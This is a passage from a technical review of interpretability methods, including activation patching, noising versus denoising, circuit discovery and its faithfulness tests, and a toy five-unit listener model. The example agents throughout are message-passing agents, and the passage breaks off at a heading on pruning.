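*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) set a rule of this kind in advance. A patch counted as specific if it changed the log-probability gap between two answers by more than 1 when a constraint applied and by no more than 1 when it did not. Effects of 1.1 and 0.9 would meet this rule, so testing whether the two effects differ significantly would be safer.

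Another test makes the content of a message and the resulting move predict different outcomes. Suppose a grid has a red and a blue landmark, and the partner names the one with food:

- In episode 1, the message is "red" and the red landmark is on the left.
- In episode 2, the message is "blue" and the blue landmark is on the left, with the red one on the right.

The forager goes left in both episodes. The experimenter copies a component's activation from episode 1 into episode 2. If the component represents "red", the forager should now go right, which it did in neither episode. If the component represents "go left", it should still go left.

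*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) used this design to find attention heads. The model was given two entity-attribute pairs and had to give the attribute of one entity. Reversing the order of the pairs did not change the correct answer. But if a head carried the position of the relevant pair, patching it should make the model give the wrong attribute. Two heads in the first layer had most of this effect. Swapping the attributes instead identified heads that carried the answer.

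Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, also used two contrasts. Language models had to continue patterns of arbitrary words in which the third word repeated either the first or the second. Wessel identified the heads that carried the rule by changing the rule but not the answer, and the heads that retrieved the word by changing the answer but not the rule. Wessel then copied the rule heads' activations from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with one. In Llama 3.1-8B, accuracy on one rule rose from about 60 to 83 percent, even when the two prompts had no words in common, so the patch could not have worked by carrying the answer. In the two smaller models, only part of the effect remained when the words differed, so their heads may also carry something specific to the words.

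### Choosing the counterfactual and the measure

Patching can find only components whose activation differs between the two runs. A unit that detects only whether a message has arrived will have the same activation for "north" and "east", so swapping those messages will not reveal it. Comparing "north" with an empty channel could reveal it, but an empty channel may be unfamiliar to the agent. Zhang and Emu note that earlier work on patching favours realistic replacements over random noise for the same reason.

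The scale of the measurement also matters. Suppose message A gives the listener log-odds of +4 for choosing object A, message B gives −4, and four components each contribute a quarter of the difference. Patching one of them raises the log-odds from −4 to −2.

| Measure | Before the patch | After the patch | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −4 | −2 | 25% |
| Probability of choosing A | 0.018 | 0.119 | 10% |
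| Most likely choice | B | B | 0% |

Log-odds give the right share here because the contributions add up on that scale. If the experimenter recorded only which object the listener chose, all four components would seem irrelevant.

The measure should also show whether the action moves in the expected direction. *STAGE* (2026) reports a preliminary test on OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot. The researchers copied activations from runs on prompts with a different target into runs on the original prompts. The patched actions differed from the originals by 1.135 on average, almost as much as the actions for the two targets differed from each other (1.290), so the patch would look successful if judged only by the size of the change. But the patched actions were still 1.344 away from those for the new target, and only 37 percent of patches moved the action towards it.

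### Interactions that single patches hide

The fourth run in the listener example gave a different share because the component's effect depended on the rest of the network. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measure this dependence with all four runs:

$$\text{interaction}=Y(A,c_A)-Y(B,c_A)-Y(A,c_B)+Y(B,c_B)$$

This is the formula for the interaction between two ablated units, where one unit is the component and the other is everything that bypasses it. The total effect is the sum of the direct effect, the indirect effect and the interaction. In the example, the interaction is 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.7 + 0.1 = −0.2.

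Patching from A into B is called *denoising* because it restores part of the original run, and it gives the indirect effect alone. Patching from B into A is called *noising*, and it gives the indirect effect plus the interaction. Their results can differ completely. For example, suppose units 1 and 2 both register the message. One listener chooses A if either unit signals A, while another chooses A only if both do.

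| Run | Either unit is enough | Both units are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Message A | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Message B | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Message B, unit 1 from A (denoising) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Message A, unit 1 from B (noising) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Interaction | −0.8 | +0.8 |

Denoising finds unit 1 in the first listener but misses it in the second, and noising does the reverse. An ineffective patch therefore doesn't show that the information lies elsewhere, although *PatchLens* suggests it does. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) is more careful. It could predict how decisive an agent would be from the agent's activations, but adding a direction associated with an action produced that action in only 3.6 percent of cases, the same rate as a random direction. It concludes only that these edits did not control the action, since the agent might still use the information.

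Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested how much interactions matter in real language models. They gave GPT-2 small the same task Li and Janson used, which is to predict who receives an object. The original sentences repeat one name, and the counterfactual sentences use three different names. The team patched every attention head on 1,000 sentence pairs and measured the model's preference for the correct name.

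One head that copies the recipient's name had the largest effect under denoising, 2.575, but only 0.294 under noising. Four backup heads that behave similarly ranked between 4th and 12th under denoising and between 15th and 128th under noising. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 under noising, but only one of them did under denoising. Restoring one of these heads alone does little when the sentence has no repeated name for the other heads to use.

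The two rankings agreed more closely when the counterfactual was more similar to the original. Their correlation was 0.996 for a grammatical task in which one word changed between singular and plural, 0.919 when the two names in the recipient task swapped places, and 0.509 when all the names changed (0.15 in GPT-2 medium). Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain this pattern by proving that a linear response produces no interaction and that, for a smooth response, the interaction is at most the product of how far the component moves, how far everything around it moves, and the response's greatest curvature between the runs.

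A close counterfactual can hide mechanisms too, so it doesn't solve the problem. With the swapped names, four heads that help detect repetition would not rank in the top 26 under noising. For the forager, changing one symbol is the smallest possible change to a message, but it may still change the hidden state a lot, so the interactions need to be measured.

The effects of noising separate groups of components also don't sum to the effect of noising them together. Noising the 26 heads that researchers had identified as the circuit for this task lowered GPT-2's preference for the correct name by about 4.8, but noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Noising the other 118 heads lowered the preference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already noised.

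The sign of a component's interaction is a clue to its role but does not identify its partners. Backup heads tended to have negative interactions, but for three of the four backup heads that resemble the main name-copying heads, patching the main heads hardly changed the backup head's effect. An experimenter can run all four conditions for each of the forager's units, then patch pairs or groups of units with large interactions.

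Testing patching on artificial networks could miss this weakness. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found practically no interactions in 99 of 129 small transformers that a compiler had built from written programs. A method that works perfectly on those networks may still fail on one that learned its solution through training.

### Patching a direction instead of a unit

If a component is a direction $v$ in the hidden state, with length 1, the patch replaces only the activity along it:

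$$h'=h_B+v\,v^\top(h_A-h_B)$$

This can produce an effect through a *dormant pathway*, one that the message does not normally use. For example, in the forager that ignored its partner, a swap along the diagonal between the idle unit and the turning unit made the forager turn.

Patching both units in full reveals the mistake. The idle unit changes, but the turning unit stays at −0.5 and the forager does not turn. A direction is therefore suspect if patching it has a larger effect than patching all the units it involves, although real effects that cancel out in the full patch could produce the same pattern.

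A more precise check splits the direction into a part that later weights transmit and a part that they do not, then tests whether the effect remains when the experimenter patches only the transmitted part. In this forager, the transmitted part is the turning unit, which does not differ between the messages, so patching it alone does nothing. Finding an untransmitted part is not enough to reject a mediator, because a search for directions will often include some untransmitted activity even when the rest of the direction carries the message.

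### Patching inside communicating agents

*Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (Meng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of patching inside a communicating agent, using language models that exchange text. The researchers first ran a receiver on the original message. They then removed the message or shuffled its tokens, and restored activations from the first run without restoring the message. They patched six layers together, from 15 to 90 percent of the way through the model, at positions after the message where the text was the same in every run.

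On questions that required facts from several passages, the patch reproduced over 96 percent of the changes that messages caused in the answers of Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. As a control, Meng and colleagues used the activation changes caused by a different message, rescaled to the same size. These reproduced 41 percent of the changed answers in Gemma and 55 percent in Qwen. The receiver had only two answers to choose from, so a different message may often have shifted it toward the same one. The average error in the predicted change, a finer measure, was about seven times as large with the control as with the patch in Gemma and nearly nine times as large in Qwen.

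The patched activations therefore carry something specific to each message, but this locates the effect only roughly. Near the end of the model, the activations at the last position before the answer contain most of the information that determines the answer, so restoring them should restore it. The controls also don't change the receiver's own evidence. The same activations might carry a fact equally well if the receiver had read it in its own passage, in which case they would be used to answer questions in general.

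*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) shows how to separate earlier steps from later ones in single models that read persuasive text. The researchers patched activations early in the model and recorded how this changed the attention patterns of a few heads that influence the decision. In one test, they imposed only the changed patterns on an otherwise untouched run. In another, they repeated the early patch but held the patterns at their original values. The changed patterns accounted for a substantial part of the early patch's effect. The same two tests could show whether a unit in the forager that receives messages acts through a unit that plans moves.

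Patching studies of agents that developed their own signals are hard to find. Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle for small agents. For an agent with 256 hidden units, ten time steps and four messages (twelve ordered pairs), patching each unit separately at each step takes 30,720 short runs per situation.

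## Mapping the circuit that produces or interprets a message

Patching the forager's units one at a time would show which of them carry a message's effect, but not how they pass it on. A unit that stores the partner's message might feed the units that determine the next move, so that the agent acts on the message, or it might feed only the agent's own next message, so that the agent relays what it received. A map of the connections between units would distinguish these cases.

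A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that reproduces a behaviour when the rest of the network is ablated. In a transformer, the components are usually attention heads and feedforward blocks, and an *edge* is a connection through the residual stream by which one component can pass information to a later one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) counts 80,581 edges in a language model with 410 million parameters. In the forager, a component is a hidden unit at one time step, and an edge is the weight in $U$ that connects it to a unit at the next step.

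### Finding the edges

The search needs a behaviour, pairs of contrasting inputs and a continuous score. For the forager, the two inputs in a pair could have the same view and earlier hidden state but different messages, "north" and "east". The score could be the log-odds of moving north rather than east.

Patching a unit changes what it sends to every other unit. Patching an edge changes only what it sends to one of them, and *path patching* does this along a chosen route. To test a whole circuit $C$ in a transformer, the experimenter gives each component $v$ the input

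$$v_{\text{in}}=\sum_{(u,v)\in C} z_u+\sum_{(u,v)\notin C} z'_u$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of component $u$ in the current run, and $z'_u$ is its output on the contrasting input. Edges outside the circuit therefore carry information about the contrasting input. In the forager, each term is also multiplied by the weight of its edge.

*Pruning* starts with the whole network and removes edges that make little difference. The best-known method, ACDC, which Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, considers one edge $e$ at a time and removes it if

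$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{C\setminus e})-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_C)<\tau$$

where $p$ is the intact network's output distribution and $p_C$ is the current circuit's. A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller but less accurate circuit.

*Attribution* is faster because it estimates the effect of every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass, instead of running the network once per edge:

$$\widehat{\text{effect}}_{u\to v}=(z'_u-z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_{v_{\text{in}}}m$$

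This multiplies the change in $u$'s output by the gradient of the score $m$ with respect to $v$'s input. The estimate can be poor when $m$ responds nonlinearly to that input. Suppose the score is the probability of a listener's original choice, and patching an edge moves the log-odds of that choice from +4 to −4. The probability falls by 0.96, but the estimated fall is only 0.14 because the gradient at the starting point is small. The variant EAP-IG reduces the error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs.

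The choice of method can greatly affect how much of a model's accuracy a circuit recovers. On a copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that for models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC circuits recovered 79 to 99 percent of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered only 2 to 15 percent. EAP-IG ranks edges independently, so it can select some that don't form a path from input to output. Yet a version of EAP-IG has the best average results on the MIB benchmark, so neither method is always better.

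### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A circuit is *faithful* if it behaves like the whole network. If $m$ is the intact network's score, $m_C$ is the circuit's, and $m_\varnothing$ is the score when every edge carries the contrasting input, then

$$F=\frac{m_C-m_\varnothing}{m-m_\varnothing}$$

If these scores are 0.90, 0.78 and 0.10, the circuit recovers 85 percent of the behaviour. A value above 100 percent means that the circuit leaves out edges that work against the behaviour.

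The other two tests, which Kevin Wang and colleagues used on GPT-2 small, remove further components. Let $P(S)$ be the network's performance when only the components in $S$ are intact, and let $M$ be the set of all components. A circuit is *complete* if damage affects it in the same way as it affects the whole network, so that for every subset $K$ of the circuit,

$$|P(C\setminus K)-P(M\setminus K)|\approx 0$$

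It is *minimal* if every component $v$ matters in at least some condition, so that for some subset $K$ that does not contain $v$,

$$|P(C\setminus K)-P(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))|\gg 0$$

In the earlier example, units A and B hold identical copies of a message, and accuracy is 95 percent with either copy and 25 percent with neither. We can add a third unit, D, that contributes nothing.

| Proposed circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
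|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No: without A, the circuit scores 25% and the network 95% | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes: once A is gone, removing B lowers accuracy from 95% to 25% |
| A, B and D | Yes | Yes | No: removing D never matters |

All three circuits would pass a test of faithfulness alone. Real networks contain components like B. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a backup head whose effect on the preference for the correct name grew from 0.05 to 0.31 after they ablated the main name-copying heads. Another head went from lowering the preference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. Researchers can test a circuit's completeness on only a few of its subsets, because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million.

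### Comparing a message circuit with a control circuit

A circuit can pass all three tests and still serve other tasks. To check for this, an experimenter can find one circuit for following a message and another for following a brief visual cue, then compare them. The usual measure of overlap is *intersection over union*, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. A difference in size between the circuits lowers this measure. If the message circuit has 100 edges, the cue circuit has 400, and they share 80, their intersection over union is only 80/420, or 0.19, although the cue circuit contains 80 percent of the message circuit. The experimenter should therefore also report the share of each circuit that lies inside the other.

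*Cross-task faithfulness* measures how well one task's circuit performs the other task. A simple version of this test would be misleading in the forager. The message circuit has edges from the message input but may have none from the view, in which case it would fail the cue task even if both tasks used the same hidden units. The experimenter can avoid this by leaving all the input edges intact and restricting both circuits to connections inside the hidden state.

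Even an agent with a dedicated part for reading messages should show some overlap, because both tasks end in the same moves. The two circuits would start separately and join before the output. To study speaking, the experimenter would compare sending a message about food with walking to the food. These circuits might start together and separate later.

### Circuits for formal and functional language

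Hanna and colleagues, who suspected that lesions of "language units" had simply hit outliers, made this kind of comparison in five language models: Llama-3 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2 7B, Mistral-v0.3 7B and OLMo 7B. They asked whether the models separate *formal* competence, or getting the form of language right, from *functional* competence, or using language to reason and describe the world. There were five tasks of each kind:

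- *Formal*: making verbs agree with their subjects, choosing "he" or "she", using words such as "ever" correctly, naming the category a word belongs to, and forming plurals of invented words.
- *Functional*: working out who receives an object, tracking what is in each box, recalling an object's colour, giving a war an end date later than its start, and naming capital cities.

For each task, the researchers ranked the edges by EAP-IG on 500 examples and kept the fewest top-ranked edges that recovered at least 85 percent of the model's performance. On average, the circuit contained 0.71 percent of a model's edges for verb agreement and 3.00 percent for object colours.

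| Tasks compared | Median intersection over union | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

If models had one system for formal language, the circuits for formal language tasks should overlap strongly with one another and hardly at all with other circuits. They overlapped only slightly more with one another than with the others. Chance does not explain the overlap, since two random circuits that each contain 2 percent of the edges would score about 0.01. The circuits for naming a country's capital and for naming a capital's country overlapped most, at 0.43, and those for the tasks on recipients, boxes and colours averaged 0.27.

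Arithmetic in symbols and repeating random tokens involve no grammar, but their circuits still had an average overlap of 0.09 with those for the formal tasks. Having to read the functional tasks may therefore not be the only reason that functional circuits overlap with formal ones. Every circuit included all the feedforward blocks, which made up much of the shared structure. Excluding the edges common to all tasks cut the circuits to half their size or less, but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

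Cross-task faithfulness gave more support for a division. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits performed them best, the formal tasks formed their own cluster. The separation was clearer for circuits made of whole components or single neurons. Hanna and colleagues argue that cross-task faithfulness is informative because it reflects how much each shared edge matters, while overlap counts all edges equally.

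The effect is small, however. A formal circuit recovered 85 percent of the performance on its own task but typically only 11 percent on another formal task. This suggests that formal tasks share some important edges, but the overlap is far too small to indicate a common language system.

The design would suit a communicating agent because it uses several tasks of each kind. A circuit found using only messages about food might be specific to food rather than to messages. If messages about food, obstacles and the partner's position all required the same edges, and matching visual tasks did not, those edges would be much better candidates for a message circuit.

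### Whole components and single neurons

The size of the components can decide whether circuits look specialised. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five language models, including addition, logic and science questions. For each example, they selected the 10 percent of components with the highest scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of its 1,000 examples. They then set each circuit to zero and measured the *specificity gap*:

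$$\text{gap}_A=\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

Here $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy that task A loses when the researchers remove task B's circuit, and $n$ is the number of tasks. A gap of zero means removing another task's circuit hurts task A as much as removing its own. The table gives results for EAP-IG and relevance patching, a related method that replaces the gradient with a different measure of influence.

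| Components | Mean gap, EAP-IG | Mean gap, relevance patching | Share of an example's circuit in the task's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and feedforward blocks | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 89% and 78% |
| Neurons in feedforward blocks | 29.4 points | 26.8 points | 4% and 5% |

Circuits made of attention heads and feedforward blocks were consistent between examples but hardly specific to a task. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. A large feedforward block can contain separate neurons for separate tasks, so ablating the whole block impairs all of those tasks. The addition circuit was more specific than the other circuits of heads and blocks. Ablating the components found only in that circuit removed 95 percent of the accuracy on addition and 25 percent on other tasks.

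A search for message circuits in a transformer agent should therefore use both sizes. The neurons that matter for "north" may not matter for "east", so a neuron-level search restricted to one message could miss most of the system.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

The main objection to circuit analysis is that a behaviour may have many equally good circuits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its answers perfectly. They also looked for logic gates that matched each neuron's activity, and found an average of 535.8 valid interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

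Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. The last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts required only that a circuit give the right answers, so some circuits probably contain unnecessary parts or omit backups. Tests of minimality and completeness could rule out such circuits. However, Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. They also consider the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. That would satisfy an experimenter who wants to switch off an agent's messages, but it helps less in showing that a particular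 part is dedicated to them, because another circuit might explain the same behaviour using different parts.

Bayat Makou and colleagues show that a model can appear to use specialised circuits for different inputs because more than one circuit can account for the same behaviour. They asked five language models to copy a word from earlier in a sequence, and ran ACDC separately on sequences of rare, common and intermediate words, obtaining 75 circuits across all conditions and repeated runs. The circuits for rare and common words differed, but so did those from repeated runs on words of similar frequency. A circuit found on one set of words generally worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared across most conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

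The researchers call this *phantom specialisation*. To check that their method could also detect real specialisation, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. They confirmed by ablation that six of these transformers used different components for the two rules, and the method detected the difference.

Low overlap between the forager's message circuit and its cue circuit is not enough to show that they are separate. The experimenter should find each circuit several times on fresh episodes and compare the overlap between tasks with the overlap between repeated searches for the same task. Each circuit must also fail at the other's task.

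Agents that behave identically can differ internally too. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined every possible set of hidden units in 30 recurrent networks trained to track whether the number of ones in a sequence was odd or even. All 30 were 100 percent accurate, but the smallest set of units that carried the odd-or-even information had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. A circuit found in one forager therefore can't establish how foragers in general handle messages.

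### Dependence on ablations and inputs

A circuit's faithfulness also depends on what replaces the rest of the network. Suppose the intact network scores 0.9 and the circuit scores 0.7. If the network scores 0.1 with everything ablated, faithfulness is 0.75. If a milder ablation leaves the network at 0.5 and the circuit still scores 0.7, faithfulness is 0.5. The best response is to repeat the analysis with another replacement. Li and Subramani did this with average activations instead of zeros, and their conclusions held.

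The choice of scoring method can have an even larger effect. In their study, the two methods found circuits of heads and blocks for the same task with an overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for *different* tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Message and control circuits are therefore comparable only if the experimenter finds both in the same way.

Researchers can also test a larger circuit than the one they found. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of each selected component, including edges that the search rejected. In the copying experiments, this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. An agent's message circuit could pass such a test because of edges that aren't part of it.

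Another objection is that researchers usually find a circuit on one narrow type of input. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work in which the GPT-2 circuit for naming an object's recipient failed on some ordinary sentences. But Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the same circuit on prompts that broke the assumptions of the algorithm it supposedly implements, and concluded that circuits may be more flexible and general than researchers had thought. The forager's test episodes should include new parts of the grid, longer delays after a message and different partners.

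### Training networks to have small circuits

Researchers can make circuits easier to find by training the network with few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

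They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, replacing everything outside it with its average activation. When sparse and ordinary models predicted code equally well overall, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller. Removing the circuits severely impaired performance on the tasks, so they were necessary as well as sufficient. Pruning a vision transformer after training had no such effect, which supports Zhang's suggestion that sparsity has to shape the computation during learning.

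One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closed a string with the matching quotation mark. An early layer computed two signals: one marked an opening quote, and the other was positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head used the first signal to find the quote and copied the second signal to the end of the text.

Another circuit counted nested brackets by averaging a bracket signal over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause errors. The prediction was correct, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The circuit therefore explained behaviour on inputs other than those used to find it.

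The components of a small circuit may also serve other behaviours. The quotation circuit used only 9 of its main components' 41 edges, so the other 32 could serve different behaviours. Some of its nodes kept a single meaning across all the training data, but others did not.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. At a fixed size, removing more weights made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also trained sparse models to match the internal activity of ordinary ones. Changing the quotation signal in one sparse model then changed the ordinary model's choice of closing quote, though they describe these results as preliminary.

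A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, unlike in ordinary models.

The extra computation might be manageable for an agent as small as the forager, and it could make a message circuit much easier to read. But the sparsity would be imposed, so a compact circuit would not show that communication had made it compact.

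### Circuits in recurrent agents

Most circuit studies have been done on language models, and, as with patching, examples from agents that exchange messages are hard to find. Mapping a small agent's circuit is feasible but takes far more runs than patching its units. With 256 hidden units, the forager has 65,536 recurrent weights, which give 589,824 edges over ten time steps. Patching each edge for all twelve ordered pairs of messages would take about 7 million short runs per situation. The experimenter could first use attribution to narrow the edges to a few thousand candidates, then patch those individually.

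An experimenter who suspects that one group of units passes information to another can test that link without mapping the whole circuit. Wessel took the average output of heads that carry a rule and added it to a language model that had seen no examples of the rule. Accuracy rose from 1 to 86 percent. It fell to 13 percent when Wessel also ablated the heads that retrieve the answer, so the added signal's effect depended on those heads. In the forager, the experimenter could insert the stored activity for "north" into an episode without a useful message, then ablate the units thought to turn messages into moves, using the visual cue as a control.

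Researchers can also map a recurrent agent by tracking how its hidden state changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes work from the 1990s that sorted a recurrent network's hidden states into groups and treated its decisions as steps between those groups. In the forager, the message "north" might move the agent from a searching state to a heading-north state. Such a map would describe how the agent uses a message over time, but it would not locate the units responsible, because each state involves the whole hidden layer.

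## The methods compared on a small agent whose wiring is known

Nobody knows in advance which units of a trained network handle messages, so it is hard to tell when a method has picked the wrong ones. Researchers therefore also test their methods on networks whose structure is known. *Tracr* (2023) compiles written programs into transformers, and *InterpBench* (2024) offers transformers that implement a known circuit but have weights and activations more like those of ordinary models. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls for toy models with redundancy built in. The listener below is such a model, small enough to check by hand. It was invented for illustration and is not evidence about any trained agent.

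### Five hidden units

The listener receives a message $m$, makes its own observation $o$, and gets a cue $c$ that determines which of the two to follow. Each is 0 or 1, and all eight combinations are equally likely. The correct action is $m$ when $c=1$ (a message trial) and $o$ when $c=0$ (an observation trial). The hidden units and the action are

$$h_1=h_2=h_5=m,\qquad h_3=o,\qquad h_4=1$$

$$a=h_4\,\big[\,c\cdot\max(h_1,h_2)+(1-c)\,h_3\,\big]$$

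The intact listener is always right. Units $h_1$ and $h_2$ are interchangeable copies of the message, and $h_5$ is a third copy that has no effect. Unit $h_4$ is a switch that must be on for the listener to choose action 1.

Together, $h_1$ and $h_2$ form the component dedicated to interpreting messages. Each carries a copy of the message, and the listener needs at least one of them for message trials but neither for observation trials. An ideal method would return only these two units. It would leave out $h_5$, which carries the message but isn't necessary, and $h_4$, which is necessary for both kinds of trial but doesn't carry the message.

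If we change the message and keep $o$ and $c$ fixed, the action changes in every message trial and in no observation trial. The listener therefore uses messages, so there is message processing to locate.

### Probes and clusters

A probe decodes the message perfectly from $h_1$, $h_2$ or $h_5$, but does no better than chance on $h_3$ or $h_4$. It wrongly picks out $h_5$ because its accuracy depends on a unit's activity, not on where the unit's output goes. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that trained networks also encoded a property even when it varied at random and was irrelevant to their task.

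Clustering by activity makes the same mistake. Units $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_5$ have a correlation of 1 with one another and 0 with $h_3$. Unit $h_4$ never varies, so its correlation with any other unit is undefined (0/0) and the experimenter has to leave it out. Measuring how closely two units are linked given all the others, as Xu did with attention heads, doesn't separate $h_5$ from $h_1$ and $h_2$ either. If every unit has a little independent noise, the partial correlation is about 0.5 between any two of the three copies and 0 between any of them and $h_3$.

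We can also draw a graph of direct dependences, with an edge wherever one value is computed directly from another. It has nine edges: three from $m$ to its copies, one from $o$ to $h_3$, and five into the action, from $h_1$, $h_2$, $h_3$, $h_4$ and $c$. The division with the highest modularity ($Q=0.29$) has three groups:

- $m$, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_5$
- $o$ and $h_3$
- $c$, $h_4$ and the action

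Unit $h_5$ is in the message group because its only edge connects it to $m$. In this listener, it is easy to see that $h_5$ has no outgoing edges. A unit that has no effect is harder to spot in a large trained network, where almost every unit has some outgoing weights, whether or not they matter.

### Removing units

Setting units to zero gives these accuracies:

| Units set to zero | Message trials | Observation trials |
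|---|---|---|
| $h_1$, $h_2$ or $h_5$ alone | 100% | 100% |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 50% | 100% |
| $h_3$ | 100% | 50% |
| $h_4$ | 50% | 50% |

A score of 50 percent means that the listener always chooses action 0, which is right half the time. Removing $h_1$ and $h_2$ together and removing $h_3$ alone produce a perfect double dissociation, but removing one unit at a time does not reveal either copy of the message.

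*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports a milder case in a small trained classifier, where removing two particular units together did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. Mueller notes that researchers had not yet shown exact redundancy in large language models, where the effects of several components usually add up. Compensation is often partial, and in *The Hydra Effect* it made up for about 70 percent of the loss in middle layers. A counterpart of $h_1$ in a real network might therefore look weak rather than irrelevant.

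Testing pairs solves the problem here. Of the ten possible pairs, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the only one whose disabling impairs only message trials. But an agent with 256 units has 32,640 pairs and about 2.8 million groups of three, and the experimenter doesn't know how many copies to look for.

Clustering can narrow the search. Removing the whole cluster of $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_5$ leaves accuracy at 50 percent on message trials and 100 percent on observation trials. This is the pattern expected from removing the units that handle messages, but the cluster contains one unit too many. Restoring the units one at a time shows that the extra unit is $h_5$, because restoring either $h_1$ or $h_2$ returns message accuracy to 100 percent, while restoring $h_5$ leaves it at 50 percent.

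The results also depend on the replacement value. Zeroing $h_1$ is harmless only because the maximum is still 1 when the other copy is 1. Fixing $h_1$ at 1 lowers accuracy on message trials to 50 percent, and replacing it with its value from a random trial lowers accuracy to 75 percent. In both cases the damage is spoofing, because a false 1 in $h_1$ overrides the correct 0 in $h_2$. Mean ablation would leave $h_4$ at 1, so it would not reveal the switch.

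Shapley values detect both copies:

| Unit | Message trials | Observation trials |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 8.3 points | 0 |
| $h_2$ | 8.3 points | 0 |
| $h_3$ | 0 | 25 points |
| $h_4$ | 33.3 points | 25 points |
| $h_5$ | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy on message trials rises by 50 points once $h_4$ and at least one copy are intact. When we restore the units in random order, $h_4$ completes this combination unless it is restored before both copies, so it accounts for the rise in two-thirds of the orders. Each copy accounts for it in one-sixth. The equal values for the copies and the zeros for $h_5$ follow from general properties that *Neuron Shapley* proves. A ranking by message trials alone would put the switch far above the units that hold the message, so we need to compare the two columns to identify $h_1$ and $h_2$ as dedicated to messages.

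### Swapping activations

Patching a unit with its value under the opposite message, with $o$ and $c$ unchanged, gives these results on message trials:

| Units patched | Action when the message is 1 | Action when the message is 0 | Share of actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| $h_3$, $h_4$ or $h_5$ | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Patching $h_1$ works in only one direction because a 1 in either copy is enough to produce action 1. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls this structure an OR gate. The label depends on which action we want to explain, however. Action 0 requires both copies to be 0, so for that action the same pair is an AND gate. Starting only from message 1 would therefore miss $h_1$, and starting only from message 0 would attribute the whole effect to it.

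Patching correctly excludes $h_5$, because no later part of the listener uses it. It also misses $h_4$, because $h_4$ has the same value under both messages. Missing $h_4$ is an advantage when searching for message units, but the listener still needs $h_4$, so patching gives an incomplete account of what the listener needs.

Estimating the effect of a patch from gradients creates another problem. We can replace $\max(h_1,h_2)$ with $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-h_1-h_2)$, where ReLU outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise. The intact listener behaves as before. But when the message is 1, the gradient with respect to each copy is 0, so the estimated effects add up to 0 even though patching both copies reverses the action. When the message is 0, the gradient is 1 and the estimate for each copy is correct.

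### Pruning

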